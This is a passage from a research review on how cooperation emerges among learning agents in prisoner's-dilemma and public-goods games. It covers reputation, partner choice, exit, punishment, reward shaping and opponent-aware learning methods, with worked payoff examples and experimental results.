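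In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 2 and being exploited −3. Agents see two of a partner's past moves, and the few committed agents choose at random. A partner seen to have defected once will defect again with probability 1/6, so defecting against it gains 4/3 on average. But an average of two later partners will see that defection. If one in six agents responds to it by defecting, the expected loss is also 4/3. Ordinary agents who see one defection then do equally well by defecting or cooperating, which is consistent with a sixth of them defecting and the rest cooperating.

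In the donation game, defecting gains c against either a cooperator or a defector, so the game lies exactly on the boundary. Cooperation is possible there, but Heller and Mohlin find that only defection can withstand a small group of agents changing strategy together. In the game Leung and Turrini used to study the exit option, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Heller and Mohlin's result implies that samples of past moves could not sustain cooperation between strangers in that game, but about 85% of Leung and Turrini's learners cooperated when they could stay with their partners. The two populations differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that continued contact can help where a limited record would not.

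With a better record, cooperation can be stable in every prisoner's dilemma. This record shows agents only what a partner did to those who cooperated with it. Punishing a defector therefore does not appear on the punisher's record, much as stern judging lets an agent keep its good label after refusing to cooperate with a bad partner.

### Fixed pairs and strangers in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested whether people would sustain cooperation through contagious punishment. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 14 or 6. In some sessions they kept the same partner throughout a game, and in others they got a random partner every round. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing (γ = 0.9). Sessions lasted about 100 rounds, divided into several games.

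Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 cents and mutual defection 10. A player who defected against a cooperator got 30 cents, and the cooperator got nothing. Subtracting 10 from every payoff gives a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, so c/b is 0.5. Duffy and Ochs checked that contagious punishment could support full cooperation at these payoffs in groups of up to 30, even without a public signal. The students also saw the random number that determined whether the game continued, which they could have used as a signal to stop punishing.

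In groups of 14, the average cooperation rates were:

| | Fixed pairs | Random matching |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first game | 48% | 43% |
| First half of the session | 46% | 11% |
| Second half of the session | 63% | 5% |
| All rounds | 55% | 8% |

The students behaved similarly in both conditions at first but diverged as they gained experience. With random partners, cooperation tended to recover at the start of each new game because a few players tried cooperating again, but these attempts became rarer.

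Cooperation rates in groups of six did not differ significantly from those in groups of 14 under either kind of matching. Cooperation should be easier to sustain in the smaller groups, because a player who defects should meet defection in return sooner. But only three sessions of each kind had six players, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

In other sessions, Duffy and Ochs switched the matching method partway through. Cooperation fell immediately when players moved from fixed pairs to random partners and rose sharply when they moved the other way. The players' earlier habits therefore made little difference after the switch.

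Limited information about random partners did not make up for the lack of a fixed partner. When players could see a random partner's last move, they cooperated in fewer than 20% of rounds, not significantly more than when they had no information. Seeing the average payoff from the partner's previous encounter, which reveals whether either player defected, increased cooperation significantly, but it stayed below 20%.

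Many of the students would have cooperated with strangers if they had expected enough others to do the same. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs first asked each player how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would do so in a single game. In each session, 50% to 79% of the players named a number, typically about eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. When these groups then played repeated games with random partners, cooperation averaged only 4%.

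These results are consistent with the theory of contagious punishment, in which universal defection is also an equilibrium, but they suggest that people are unlikely to find the cooperative equilibrium unaided. When partners were fixed, however, most participants learned to cooperate without any information about others' past conduct.

Whether reinforcement learners can discover contagious punishment is still an open question. Neither Anastassacos and colleagues nor Leung and Turrini report learners discovering it, and their learners ended up defecting under random matching. Geng and colleagues studied direct reciprocity only in pairs that stayed together.

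Learners would probably find this difficult. An agent must know whether it has ever met a defection, which it can't learn from its current partner's last move alone. And if agents choose by coin toss at first, half of them meet a defection in the first round, so an agent has almost no chance to learn what happens when it defects in a cooperative population.

### Surroundings that show the damage

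Agents can also respond to what past behaviour has done to their surroundings. Geng and colleagues modelled this with a donation game that has a productive state and a degraded one. Cooperating always costs 1, but it gives the partner 5 in the productive state and only 2 in the degraded one. The next round takes place in the productive state if both agents cooperate and in the degraded state if either defects. The agents see only the current state, so they don't need to remember their partner's moves.

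In this game, it can be stable for both agents to cooperate in both states. An agent that defects once saves 1 now, but in the next round it receives 2 from its partner instead of 5. Mutual cooperation in that round restores the productive state, so the loss ends there. Writing b_A and b_B for the benefits in the productive and degraded states, cooperation pays if

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b_A-b_B}$$

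which is 1/3 with these payoffs. At γ = 0.9, cooperating from now on is worth 40, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 38.3. At γ = 0.3, the later loss of 3 is worth only 0.9 now, so defecting is the better choice.

Unconditional cooperation can't be stable in an ordinary fixed pair, because the partner never responds to a defection. Here the environment penalizes defection, so the partner doesn't have to. Agents can also cooperate in the productive state and defect in the degraded one. If they rarely explore, this strategy is stable for γ above c/b_A, or 0.2. But it resembles grim trigger and is just as fragile. With ε = 0.1, it fails once γ exceeds about 0.88, whereas cooperating in both states is stable for any γ above about 0.37. In simulations that began with defection, the agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

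The two agents in this model always stay together, but the threshold would be the same if an agent stayed in one place and met a new partner every round, as long as each partner also cooperated in both states. An agent that defected would still spend the next round in the degraded state and lose 3.

Cooperation depends on the agent having to live with the damage it causes. If it moved to a different place every round, it would meet its next partner in surroundings that other agents had shaped. Defecting would again save it 1 and lead to no later loss. Repeated contact with the same surroundings can therefore replace repeated contact with the same partner, but an agent needs one or the other.

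Sharing the surroundings with more agents weakens the incentive if each one causes only part of the damage. Geng and colleagues studied this in a public goods game, in which each cooperator in a group of k agents pays c into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally among all k. This factor is r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one. The chance that the productive state degrades equals the share of members that defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. With enough patience and a large enough difference between the states, cooperating in both is stable if

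$$k < r_A+\gamma\,(r_A-r_B)$$

With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the right-hand side is about 4.4, so groups of up to four can sustain cooperation. In simulations with 105 agents on a network of overlapping groups, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as the groups grew.

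## The view that the learners themselves must be different

Two agents in a fixed pair have little need for a reputation system, because each sees directly how its partner behaves and will meet that partner again. Yet they often learn to defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave each agent the exact direction in which changing its behaviour would raise its expected return, so it did not have to estimate this from small samples. Pairs that started with random strategies still learned to defect with high probability in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma.

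Researchers who want to change the learner take this as evidence that the obstacle is how agents learn. An independent learner is selfish because it ignores its partner's reward. It is also short-sighted, even with a discount factor close to 1, because it treats the partner's behaviour as fixed when the partner is learning too.

### Giving weight to the partner's reward

The simplest change is to add w times the partner's reward to the agent's own. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 5, so it changes the agent's total by 5w − 1. The temptation to defect disappears if w exceeds 0.2. At w = 0.3, the agent's totals are:

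| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent defects | 4.7 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 in both columns, so the agent will learn to cooperate even with random strangers, without memory, labels or a second meeting. The threshold is c/b, as it was for relatedness and for the reward for doing well against a copy of oneself.

But the added reward doesn't protect the agent from exploitation. When it cooperates with a defector, it actually earns −1 a round while the defector earns 5. It won't learn to stop cooperating, because with the added reward included, it gets 0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

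### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion makes an agent's concern for others depend on who is ahead. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. For two agents, the formula is

$$U = r - \alpha\max(r'-r,\,0) - \beta\max(r-r',\,0)$$

where r is the agent's own reward and r′ its partner's. The weight α measures something like envy, and β something like guilt.

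An agent that exploits a cooperator gets 5 while its partner gets −1, a gap of 6. Guilt lowers the value of exploiting to 5 − 6β, which is less than the 4 from mutual cooperation if β exceeds 1/6. But guilt has no effect against a defector, so defecting is still better there. With random partners and β = 0.3, the agent therefore prefers to cooperate only if more than 56% of them do. If the agent is also envious, with α = 0.3, the threshold rises to 78%, because envy makes being exploited worse.

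Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tested both feelings in two five-agent grid-world games, training the agents with an actor-critic method. Each apple gave the agent that collected it a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more are left, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games an agent could fine another, which took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the other agent's.

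Selfish learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. When guilt was built into all five agents, two of them consistently cleaned the river in Cleanup. Envy did not help there, but in Harvest a single envious agent among five was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because it fined those that took too much. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

Guilt and envy also made credit assignment easier, because they penalised overharvesting or idleness immediately, long before the apples ran out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these penalties, the benefit disappeared.

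Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β isn't comparable to the much larger 1/6 in the donation game, because in the grid games each apple enters a running total that fades gradually, and the agent loses reward at every step for any lead over the others. If the total faded by 2% a step, collecting one apple more than everyone else would eventually reduce its reward by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, more than the apple is worth.

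This approach needs its own infrastructure, because every agent must see the others' running totals. The experiments also kept five agents together in a shared environment, so they don't show how inequity-averse agents would fare with a new stranger every round.

### Rewards for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that didn't require agents to see each other's earnings. Their agents received a bonus for affecting what others did. To calculate it, an agent compares the other agent's probabilities of acting, given what the first agent actually did, with the average of those probabilities over everything it might have done:

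$$\text{influence}=D_{KL}\big[\,p(\text{other's action}\mid\text{own action})\;\|\;p(\text{other's action})\,\big]$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the other agent would have behaved the same way regardless.

Suppose a partner cooperates 90% of the time after the agent cooperates and 10% of the time after it defects. If the agent chooses by coin toss, either move earns it a bonus of about 0.37. If the agent cooperates only 5% of the time, cooperating earns about 1.46 and defecting about 0.01, because the rarer move shifts the partner furthest from its usual behaviour. The bonus could therefore help agents escape mutual defection if their partners respond to them. But if the agent cooperates 95% of the time, defecting earns the larger bonus. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence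 others in uncooperative ways.

They tested three versions in Cleanup and Harvest, again with five agents. In the basic version, some agents earned the bonus for influencing others that did not. In the second, agents earned it for messages that changed what others did. In the third, each agent learned its own model of the others and used it to estimate its influence. Total rewards at the end of training were:

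| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with learned models | 392 | 588 |

Every version improved on the selfish learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Jaques and colleagues reported results from the best settings they found, with five runs each. They left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one less competitor makes it easier for the rest to harvest sustainably.

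Some of the improvement came from better information. In one Cleanup run, the influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple. Another agent, which couldn't see that part of the orchard, used these movements as a sign that apples had grown. This coordination is useful, but it is different from resisting a temptation to defect.

Jaques and colleagues also built agents to value others' combined reward directly, at 0.85 of their own. The groups earned more in total, but very unequally. In Cleanup, no run with a total reward above 20 gave every agent a positive reward. Some agents never received anything, as one might expect if cleaning for others is almost as rewarding as eating.

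### Who would install these rewards?

Someone has to give agents these concerns, and the agents' owners may face the same dilemma as the agents. In the donation game, an owner that makes its agent care about others loses 1 per encounter while other owners gain 5, so each owner does better to keep its own agent selfish. A single developer that trains the whole population avoids this problem, and may find changing a reward simpler than running a reputation system.

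Sometimes only some of the learners need to change. One envious agent was enough in Harvest, and Jaques and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single agent that cared about others' rewards significantly helped its group. But Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents were "quite exploitable" and needed a population of the same kind, which fits the 56% threshold in the donation game. Envious agents can defend themselves, but only by imposing fines that waste much of what cooperation produces.

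One option in Li and colleagues' 2026 experiments continues this line of work by including reputation in agents' rewards. Other recent methods leave the agents selfish but change what they take into account when they learn.

### Anticipating what the partner will learn

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), addresses the short-sightedness. A naive learner changes its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with the partner's parameters θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA learner instead raises

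$$V_1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$$

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, because the partner learns from how the agent treats it. The agent can therefore gain by changing its own behaviour in ways that teach the partner to cooperate.

A small example shows why this leads to Tit-for-Tat. Suppose the partner cooperates with a single probability y. The agent cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperated and q after it defected. Over many rounds, their average payoffs are

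$$V_1=5y-\big[py+q(1-y)\big],\qquad V_2=5\big[py+q(1-y)\big]-y$$

A naive agent treats y as fixed, so raising p or q only lowers its return. If p, q and y all start at 0.5, the return falls at a rate of 0.5 as either p or q rises. The agent therefore lowers both and ends up defecting.

The partner's return changes with y at a rate of 5(p − q) − 1. If the partner takes naive learning steps of size η, it changes y by η[5(p − q) − 1], so it learns to cooperate only if p exceeds q by more than 0.2. This is the same c/b threshold as before, but the agent can now influence whether it is met. Raising p increases the partner's step at a rate of 5η, and each unit of y is worth 5 to the agent, which adds 25η to the pull on p. Raising q reduces the partner's step at the same rate, which subtracts 25η from the pull on q. With η = 0.1, the pull on p changes from −0.5 to +2 and the pull on q from −0.5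 to −3, so the agent learns to return cooperation and to withhold it after a defection.

Foerster and colleagues found this pattern in 50 training runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Naive pairs averaged about −2 a round, the payoff for mutual defection, while LOLA pairs mostly learned Tit-for-Tat. *LOQA* (2024), which presents a later method in the same line, lists the payoffs commonly used for this test. Apart from an added constant, these match the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a much harder case than b = 5.

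The first version of LOLA needed exact knowledge of the partner's parameters and returns. Foerster and colleagues got similar but noisier results when agents estimated the effects from sampled play. LOLA agents also learned to cooperate in a grid-world game while inferring the partner's policy from its behaviour. They report that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA. An agent's owner would then have a selfish reason to install LOLA, but not to install concern for others.

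When both partners use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same expectation and develops a more stable learning rule. COLA instead tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent.

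A more basic objection is that an agent can shape only a partner whose learning it can affect. Foerster and colleagues tested pairs that stayed together while they learned. Under random matching with no information, an agent can't treat cooperators and defectors differently, so p must equal q. Each unit increase in y then lowers the partner's return by 1, whatever the agent does. LOLA's additional term is therefore zero, and the agent learns to defect as a naive learner would.

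Seeing a stranger's last move would restore only a little influence. In a population of 20, each agent is only one of the 19 partners from which another agent learns. The additional pull therefore falls from 25η to about 1.3η, assuming each agent has a single probability of cooperating with everyone it meets. The agent would then gain by raising p only if its partners took learning steps of more than 0.38, instead of 0.02. Learning-aware methods therefore seem to complement repeated contact rather than replace it.

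### Adapting during the encounter

Newer methods no longer require knowledge of how the partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained agents that base each move on everything that has happened in the current encounter. These agents can adapt to a partner from round to round without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning.

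Each encounter was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Half the time, an agent faced another learner. Otherwise it faced a randomly drawn fixed strategy that responded only to the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. Across ten runs, agents learned to cooperate with each other with both a standard actor-critic method and a new method that predicts how the game will continue.

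Weis and colleagues explain this in steps and trained separate agents to test each one. An agent that faces varied strategies first learns to work out what its partner is doing and find the best response. This makes it vulnerable to extortion. With b = 5 and c = 1, suppose a partner cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. The agent earns 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2 a round by always cooperating and 0 by always defecting, so it adapts by cooperating. The extortioner then earns 4.4 a round, more than the 4 it would earn from mutual cooperation. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to extort it.

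When two extortioners meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. In the experiment, they became more cooperative, first within encounters and then, as they updated their parameters, from one encounter to the next.

Cooperation collapsed when Weis and colleagues told agents at the start their partner's identity or strategy, though not its past conduct. An agent with this information no longer needs to infer its partner's strategy as it plays, so it loses the adaptiveness that made it open to influence. Agents that trained only against another learner also defected, but they had missed the initial training on random strategies too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meeting varied partners.

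These agents had no reputations and could not choose their partners, and they could face a different kind of partner in each encounter. But each encounter lasted 100 rounds, which gave each agent time to influence its partner and benefit from doing so.

### Judging a partner by one's own earnings

An agent can also reciprocate without seeing its partner's moves or predicting how the partner will learn. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) builds agents that decide whether to keep cooperating based only on the rewards they have received so far.

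For example, an agent might cooperate in the first round and afterwards only while its average reward is at least 2. With a steady cooperator, it earns 4 a round and keeps cooperating. With a steady defector, it loses 1 in the first round, then always defects and loses nothing more. With a partner that cooperates half the time, the agent's average reward settles near 2, so it also cooperates about half the time. If the partner raises its cooperation from 50% to 55%, the agent raises its own from 50% to 75%, so the partner gains by cooperating more.

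One worry is that kind agents are easy to exploit. Peysakhovich and Lerer address it with agents designed to cooperate with cooperators, resist defectors and give everyone else a reason to cooperate. They build the strategies with deep reinforcement learning and report success both in theory and in experiments that go beyond simple payoff tables.

Bad luck can mislead such an agent. Suppose a partner always tries to help but its help arrives only 40% of the time. Mutual cooperation then yields an average of 1, below the cutoff of 2, and the agent abandons a cooperative partner. If the agent knew how often help failed, it could solve this by lowering the cutoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer accept that judging by consequences alone is sometimes not enough and that agents may also need to understand intentions.

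The strategy is also less of a discovery by the learner than Tit-for-Tat is under LOLA, because its designers decide in advance that the agent will reciprocate. It suits a lasting partnership better than random matching. If one stranger exploited the agent, its low earnings would lead it to defect against the next stranger, who might be innocent. Defection could then spread as it does under contagious punishment.

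### New partners between repeated games

Merrill and McAvoy (2025) report in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games* that purely selfish agents can learn to cooperate because their partners change at random, with no partner choice, exit option or reputation. This claim appears to contradict much of the evidence on random matching.

In the main experiment, 50 agents formed random pairs, and each pair played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents chose each move based on what both players had done in the previous round. After the game, every agent adjusted its strategy to raise its own expected return against that partner, then all the agents formed new pairs. The payoffs were 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

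Agents that kept the same partner throughout learned to defect almost immediately. Populations with changing partners also moved towards defection at first but later became largely cooperative. Merrill and McAvoy averaged ten runs and found similar results in three other social dilemmas. When agents had to estimate their returns from sampled play, populations took longer to become cooperative but still did. Populations of about ten were large enough for cooperation to emerge consistently.

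Merrill and McAvoy attribute cooperation to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate after a partner has defected. Such a strategy loses out at first but gives a defecting partner a way back to cooperation. Agents in a mixed population keep meeting forgiving strategies, but two agents that stay paired and both defect never meet one.

The results conflict less with earlier studies than they appear to. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that Anastassacos and colleagues and Leung and Turrini may have found defection because they used Q-learning, single-round encounters or too little training. Single-round encounters with no information about partners are enough to explain the defection, because defecting always earns more in them. Merrill and McAvoy's agents change partners only between repeated games, so they can reciprocate within each game. Merrill and McAvoy describe cooperation as emerging without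 memory, but their agents' strategies depend on the last round. Their experiment shows that changing partners can help agents learn to cooperate when each encounter is long enough to sustain cooperation.

Even that result depends on the population's initial strategies. Agents with neural-network strategies reliably recovered if their initial strategies were fairly extreme, but often failed if those strategies were spread evenly over all possible probabilities. When strategies were stored as tables, the most extreme starting mix did worst, because agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect learn very slowly. Merrill and McAvoy also caution that their games are simple and that larger, more varied settings remain untested.

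In Merrill and McAvoy's simulations, two extortionate agents push each other towards defection, and reversing this takes forgiving partners. Weis and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment, where two extortioners push each other towards cooperation. This may be because Weis and colleagues' agents can adapt over 100 rounds, while Merrill and McAvoy's respond to the previous round by a fixed rule throughout an encounter. But the training methods also differ, and neither study tested the other's agents.

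## Disputed question: does choice or information do the work?

Agents that can choose or leave their partners usually also know those partners' last moves, so either the choice or the information could explain why they cooperate. If information is enough, agents should cooperate with randomly assigned strangers whose last move they can see. If choice is enough, agents that can choose or leave their partners should cooperate even when all they know about a potential partner is how their own past dealings with it went.

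### A visible last move but no choice

In the control for the partner-choice experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents were paired at random and learned to defect. If they could still see their partner's last move, the control shows that this information alone isn't enough for cooperation. If they couldn't, the control removed both choice and information, so we can't tell which one mattered.

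The paper doesn't settle this. It describes an agent's input during the game as an encoding of the partner's last move and mentions no different input for the control, so probably only the pairing changed. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe the agents as using their own previous move as well as their partner's. That is hard to reconcile with the original paper's four strategies, none of which depends on an agent's own last move. In both accounts, the agents saw their partner's last move.

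A later experiment leaves no such doubt. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) placed 32 Q-learners on networks and drew each one's opponent at random from its neighbours. Every agent saw its opponent's last move before playing. The payoffs were those of the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, shifted and rescaled.

In one type of network, any two agents were linked with a fixed probability. When this probability was above 20%, or about six neighbours per agent on average, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Seeing a stranger's last move was therefore not enough for cooperation, even with fairly favourable payoffs.

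Sparser networks had less mutual defection. In networks with hubs, it never rose above 60% when agents were more than three links apart on average. An agent with few neighbours keeps meeting the same ones, so sparse networks partly restore repeated contact. The number of neighbours isn't the only factor, though, because in a third type of network, where agents always had four neighbours on average, defection still increased as random links shortened the paths between agents. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are shorter.

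Richer information also failed to produce cooperation in one of Dasgupta and Musolesi's tests. Agents stayed with a random partner for ten rounds and could use their past interactions and a public reputation score, but they couldn't choose or punish partners. All of the agents ended up defecting.

The learners in Geng and colleagues' image-scoring simulations are an exception. They cooperated under random matching when they could see a label that contained the same information as a last move, but the experimenters didn't let them help partners that looked bad.

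### Choice based only on one's own experience

Leung and colleagues ran the opposite test in the study that introduced their Observer Model. They kept the partner choice and payoffs of Anastassacos and colleagues (b = 3, c = 1) but removed the public record. Each agent remembered only each other agent's last action toward it, and used these memories to pick a partner and decide how to play.

Mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. After about 5,000 episodes, exploitation became the most common outcome, whereas random matching leads to mutual defection. Most agents defected, and they mostly picked the few partners that always cooperated. At the peak, an average of 18 different agents picked each unconditional cooperator in a single episode.

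Agents that chose their partners freely knew little about the other agents. They learned only from their own games, and on average each picked only 1.5 different partners per episode. They tended to return to a familiar partner, which became a disadvantage when that partner changed its strategy.

The learning procedure also partly caused the low cooperation. In the original design, only the agent that chose the partner updated its estimate of how good a partner the other was. When both agents updated their estimates, mutual cooperation rose above 40%, although no agent received any information about games it hadn't played.

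### One onlooker per game

In the Observer Model, one randomly chosen agent watches each game and remembers what both players did. The observer doesn't judge them or pass the information on. In 20 runs with 30 agents, an average of over 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Both partners also updated their estimates in this model, so this result should be compared with the 40% figure rather than the 20% one.

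For most of the first 12,500 episodes, mutual cooperation and exploitation were about equally common. Tit-for-Tat then spread, and mutual cooperation passed 90% after about 17,000 episodes.

The onlookers added surprisingly little information. Thirty agents play 30 games a round, so on average each agent plays two and watches one. It sees two moves by others in its own games and two more in the game it watches. But it keeps playing with the same few partners, whereas the games it watches are random. With onlookers, the agents picked an average of 4.26 different partners per episode instead of 1.5.

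Onlookers also make it harder for an exploiter to find new victims. When agents rely only on their own experience, an agent that hasn't met the exploiter has no warning. With onlookers, that agent may have seen the exploiter's last defection and can defect against it at their first meeting.

Agents don't seem to need constant access to a public record to cooperate. In one test, they used the full record with some probability and otherwise relied on their own memories. Cooperation settled at around 85% when they used the record 30% of the time. When they used it 80% of the time, cooperation matched the level that earlier work had found with a permanently visible record.

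With 50 agents and one onlooker per game, cooperation fell to about 85%. Each agent still saw about four moves a round but had 49 others to track instead of 29. Adding a second onlooker per game brought cooperation back above 90%. Each agent then saw about six moves a round, which is nearly the same number per other agent as in the population of 30. If cooperation depends on this ratio, the number of onlookers per game would have to grow roughly in proportion to the population. Leung and colleagues leave open exactly how much information is needed.

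The 90% figure also depends on agents rarely exploring; they chose at random only 1% of the time. At 5%, the rate for moves in the 2019 experiment, they learned faster but mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. More of them cooperated unconditionally, which left the population less able to resist defectors.

### Leaving without knowing who comes next

The agents in Leung and Turrini's exit experiment could only stay or leave, but they saw each new partner's last move against someone else. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed this information in *Defection at First Sight*.

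The researchers kept the same payoffs (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for exploiting a cooperator), the population of 20 Q-learners and the 20-round episodes. An agent had to play its first game with a new partner without any information about that partner. After each game, each partner saw what the other had done and decided whether to stay. Agents could learn one rule for first meetings and another for all later rounds with the same partner.

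Cooperation reached about 75% among agents that could leave their partners, while agents under random matching quickly learned to defect. The agents that could leave still defected in the first round with each new partner and cooperated only if the pair stayed together. Earlier theorists called such a low-payoff start to a relationship a "hazing period".

After a first meeting, agents mostly either stayed whatever had happened or did the reverse of Out-for-Tat, staying if the partner had defected and leaving if it had cooperated. An agent that has just exploited a trusting stranger can avoid retaliation by leaving, and may find another to exploit. In later rounds, agents mostly followed Out-for-Tat or always stayed.

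### Why a bad first round discourages leaving

If strangers cooperated when they first met, an agent could exploit a new partner every round, because nobody would know about its earlier defections. It would earn 100 over 20 rounds, compared with 60 for a loyal cooperator.

Suppose that everyone defects in the first round with a new partner and cooperates from the second round on. A loyal agent earns 1 and then 3 in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of 58. An agent that exploits each partner in the second round and then leaves for a new one alternates between earning 1 and 5, for a total of 60. One initial round of mutual defection therefore removes almost all the profit from leaving, reducing it to 2. Russell and colleagues note that in the earlier theory, where two players start over after any deviation, one such round cannot sustain cooperation at these payoffs.

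Retaliation can be enough to favor cooperation over defection. A Tit-for-Tat player answers a first-round defection by defecting in the second, so the exploiter gets 1 instead of 5. If a quarter of its partners do this, its total falls from 60 to 50. Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation were both common among the agents after the first round. Unconditional cooperators are also needed, because two Tit-for-Tat players that start by defecting will keep defecting until one of them explores.

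Hazing is more effective in the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Defecting gains 1, but starting again with a stranger loses 4 in the next round, so staying loyal is better if γ exceeds c/(b − c) = 0.25. Win-stay-lose-shift has the same threshold in a fixed pair.

Hazing also reduces the gains from cooperation. Each agent loses 2 in the first round of every new partnership, whether it deserted its last partner or was deserted. This loss is small for a pair that lasts 20 rounds, but about a quarter of the agents were still changing partners each round at the end of training. If agents always defect in their next game after a change, mutual cooperation cannot exceed 75%, which is about the level the population reached. Much of the remaining defection may therefore come from first meetings.

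Learning was very slow. The agents learned to defect at first meetings within 100 episodes, but Out-for-Tat became dominant in later rounds only between episodes 10,000 and 100,000. Unconditional cooperation and Tit-for-Tat then took until about episode one million to displace defection in those rounds, by which point each agent had played 20 million games. Cooperation reached 75% at episode five million.

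Agents cooperated less when they had more flexible rules. When they could learn separate rules for the first, second and later rounds, they mostly defected in the first two and cooperated only from the third. Two opening rounds of defection should deter exploitation more strongly, because an agent that keeps exploiting partners and leaving would average only 2.33 a round. But mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes. Russell and colleagues think the extra strategies and frequent switching made it harder for agents to learn which behaviour led to stable partnerships.

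Graser and colleagues also find that, in a model where strategies evolve, the option to leave lets agents escape punishment by their partners but also abandon uncooperative ones. The second effect is larger, and average cooperation is substantially higher with the option than without it.

### Punishment as a rival explanation

Dasgupta and Musolesi studied whether punishment could help agents cooperate, alone or together with partner choice and reputation. Groups of five Q-learners formed pairs for ten rounds at a time, either at random or by choosing partners according to a public score. An agent's score rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. It also rose when the agent punished a defector and fell when it punished a cooperator.

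Dasgupta and Musolesi tested three punishment arrangements, each with and without partner choice. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in someone else's game (third-party punishment), or both.

The result depended on whether punishing a defector raised or lowered the punisher's own reward. Punishing took 10 from the punisher's reward and 3 from the punished agent's, but the punisher got some reward back if its target had defected. With a net loss of 3 for the punisher, no agents learned to punish and all six types of population ended up defecting, whereas all six learned to cooperate when the punisher had a net gain of 2.

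Three of those six types had partner choice and a public score. Their agents didn't learn to punish, so only choice and reputation could have sustained cooperation, and the agents still defected. This seems to contradict the 2019 result.

Several differences could explain it. The score was a running total, so one more defection hardly changed the standing of an agent with a long record, whereas in the 2019 experiment a defection replaced the agent's entire record. Agents also kept punishing at random in at least a tenth of cases, and a popular agent had more chances to make this damaging mistake. The runs lasted only 2,000 episodes, while the 2019 populations were still mostly defecting after 2,500, though the episodes may differ in length.

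In the successful runs, by contrast, agents didn't need to choose their partners to cooperate. With direct punishment alone, randomly paired agents that saw only their own and their partner's previous moves learned to cooperate. But to get this result, the experimenters rewarded punishers from outside the game. The loss of 3 also came immediately after a defection, so agents could easily connect the two.

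Partner choice made a smaller difference. Under direct punishment, it raised cooperation and made it fluctuate less, but under third-party punishment it slowed learning slightly. Combining both kinds of punishment produced the most cooperation, but also the lowest total reward because agents kept punishing cooperators by mistake. Direct punishment with partner choice produced the highest total reward, even though about a tenth of the agents kept defecting. The results were similar in populations of 5 to 30 agents.

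### When knowing more does harm

Son and colleagues also let their 32 agents choose partners freely. When agents saw only each candidate's last move, cooperation spread within 50,000 rounds. This result also addresses a doubt about the 2019 experiment, in which a cooperator lost nothing when an exploiter picked it. In Son and colleagues' experiment, an exploited agent received −0.3 and an agent that didn't play received 0, so being picked by an exploiter was worse than not playing, yet cooperation still spread.

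Seeing the last five or ten moves delayed cooperation until about round 100,000 without significantly changing its final level. A longer record lets exploiters pick safer targets, because they can tell agents that always cooperate from those that retaliate, which have some defections on their records.

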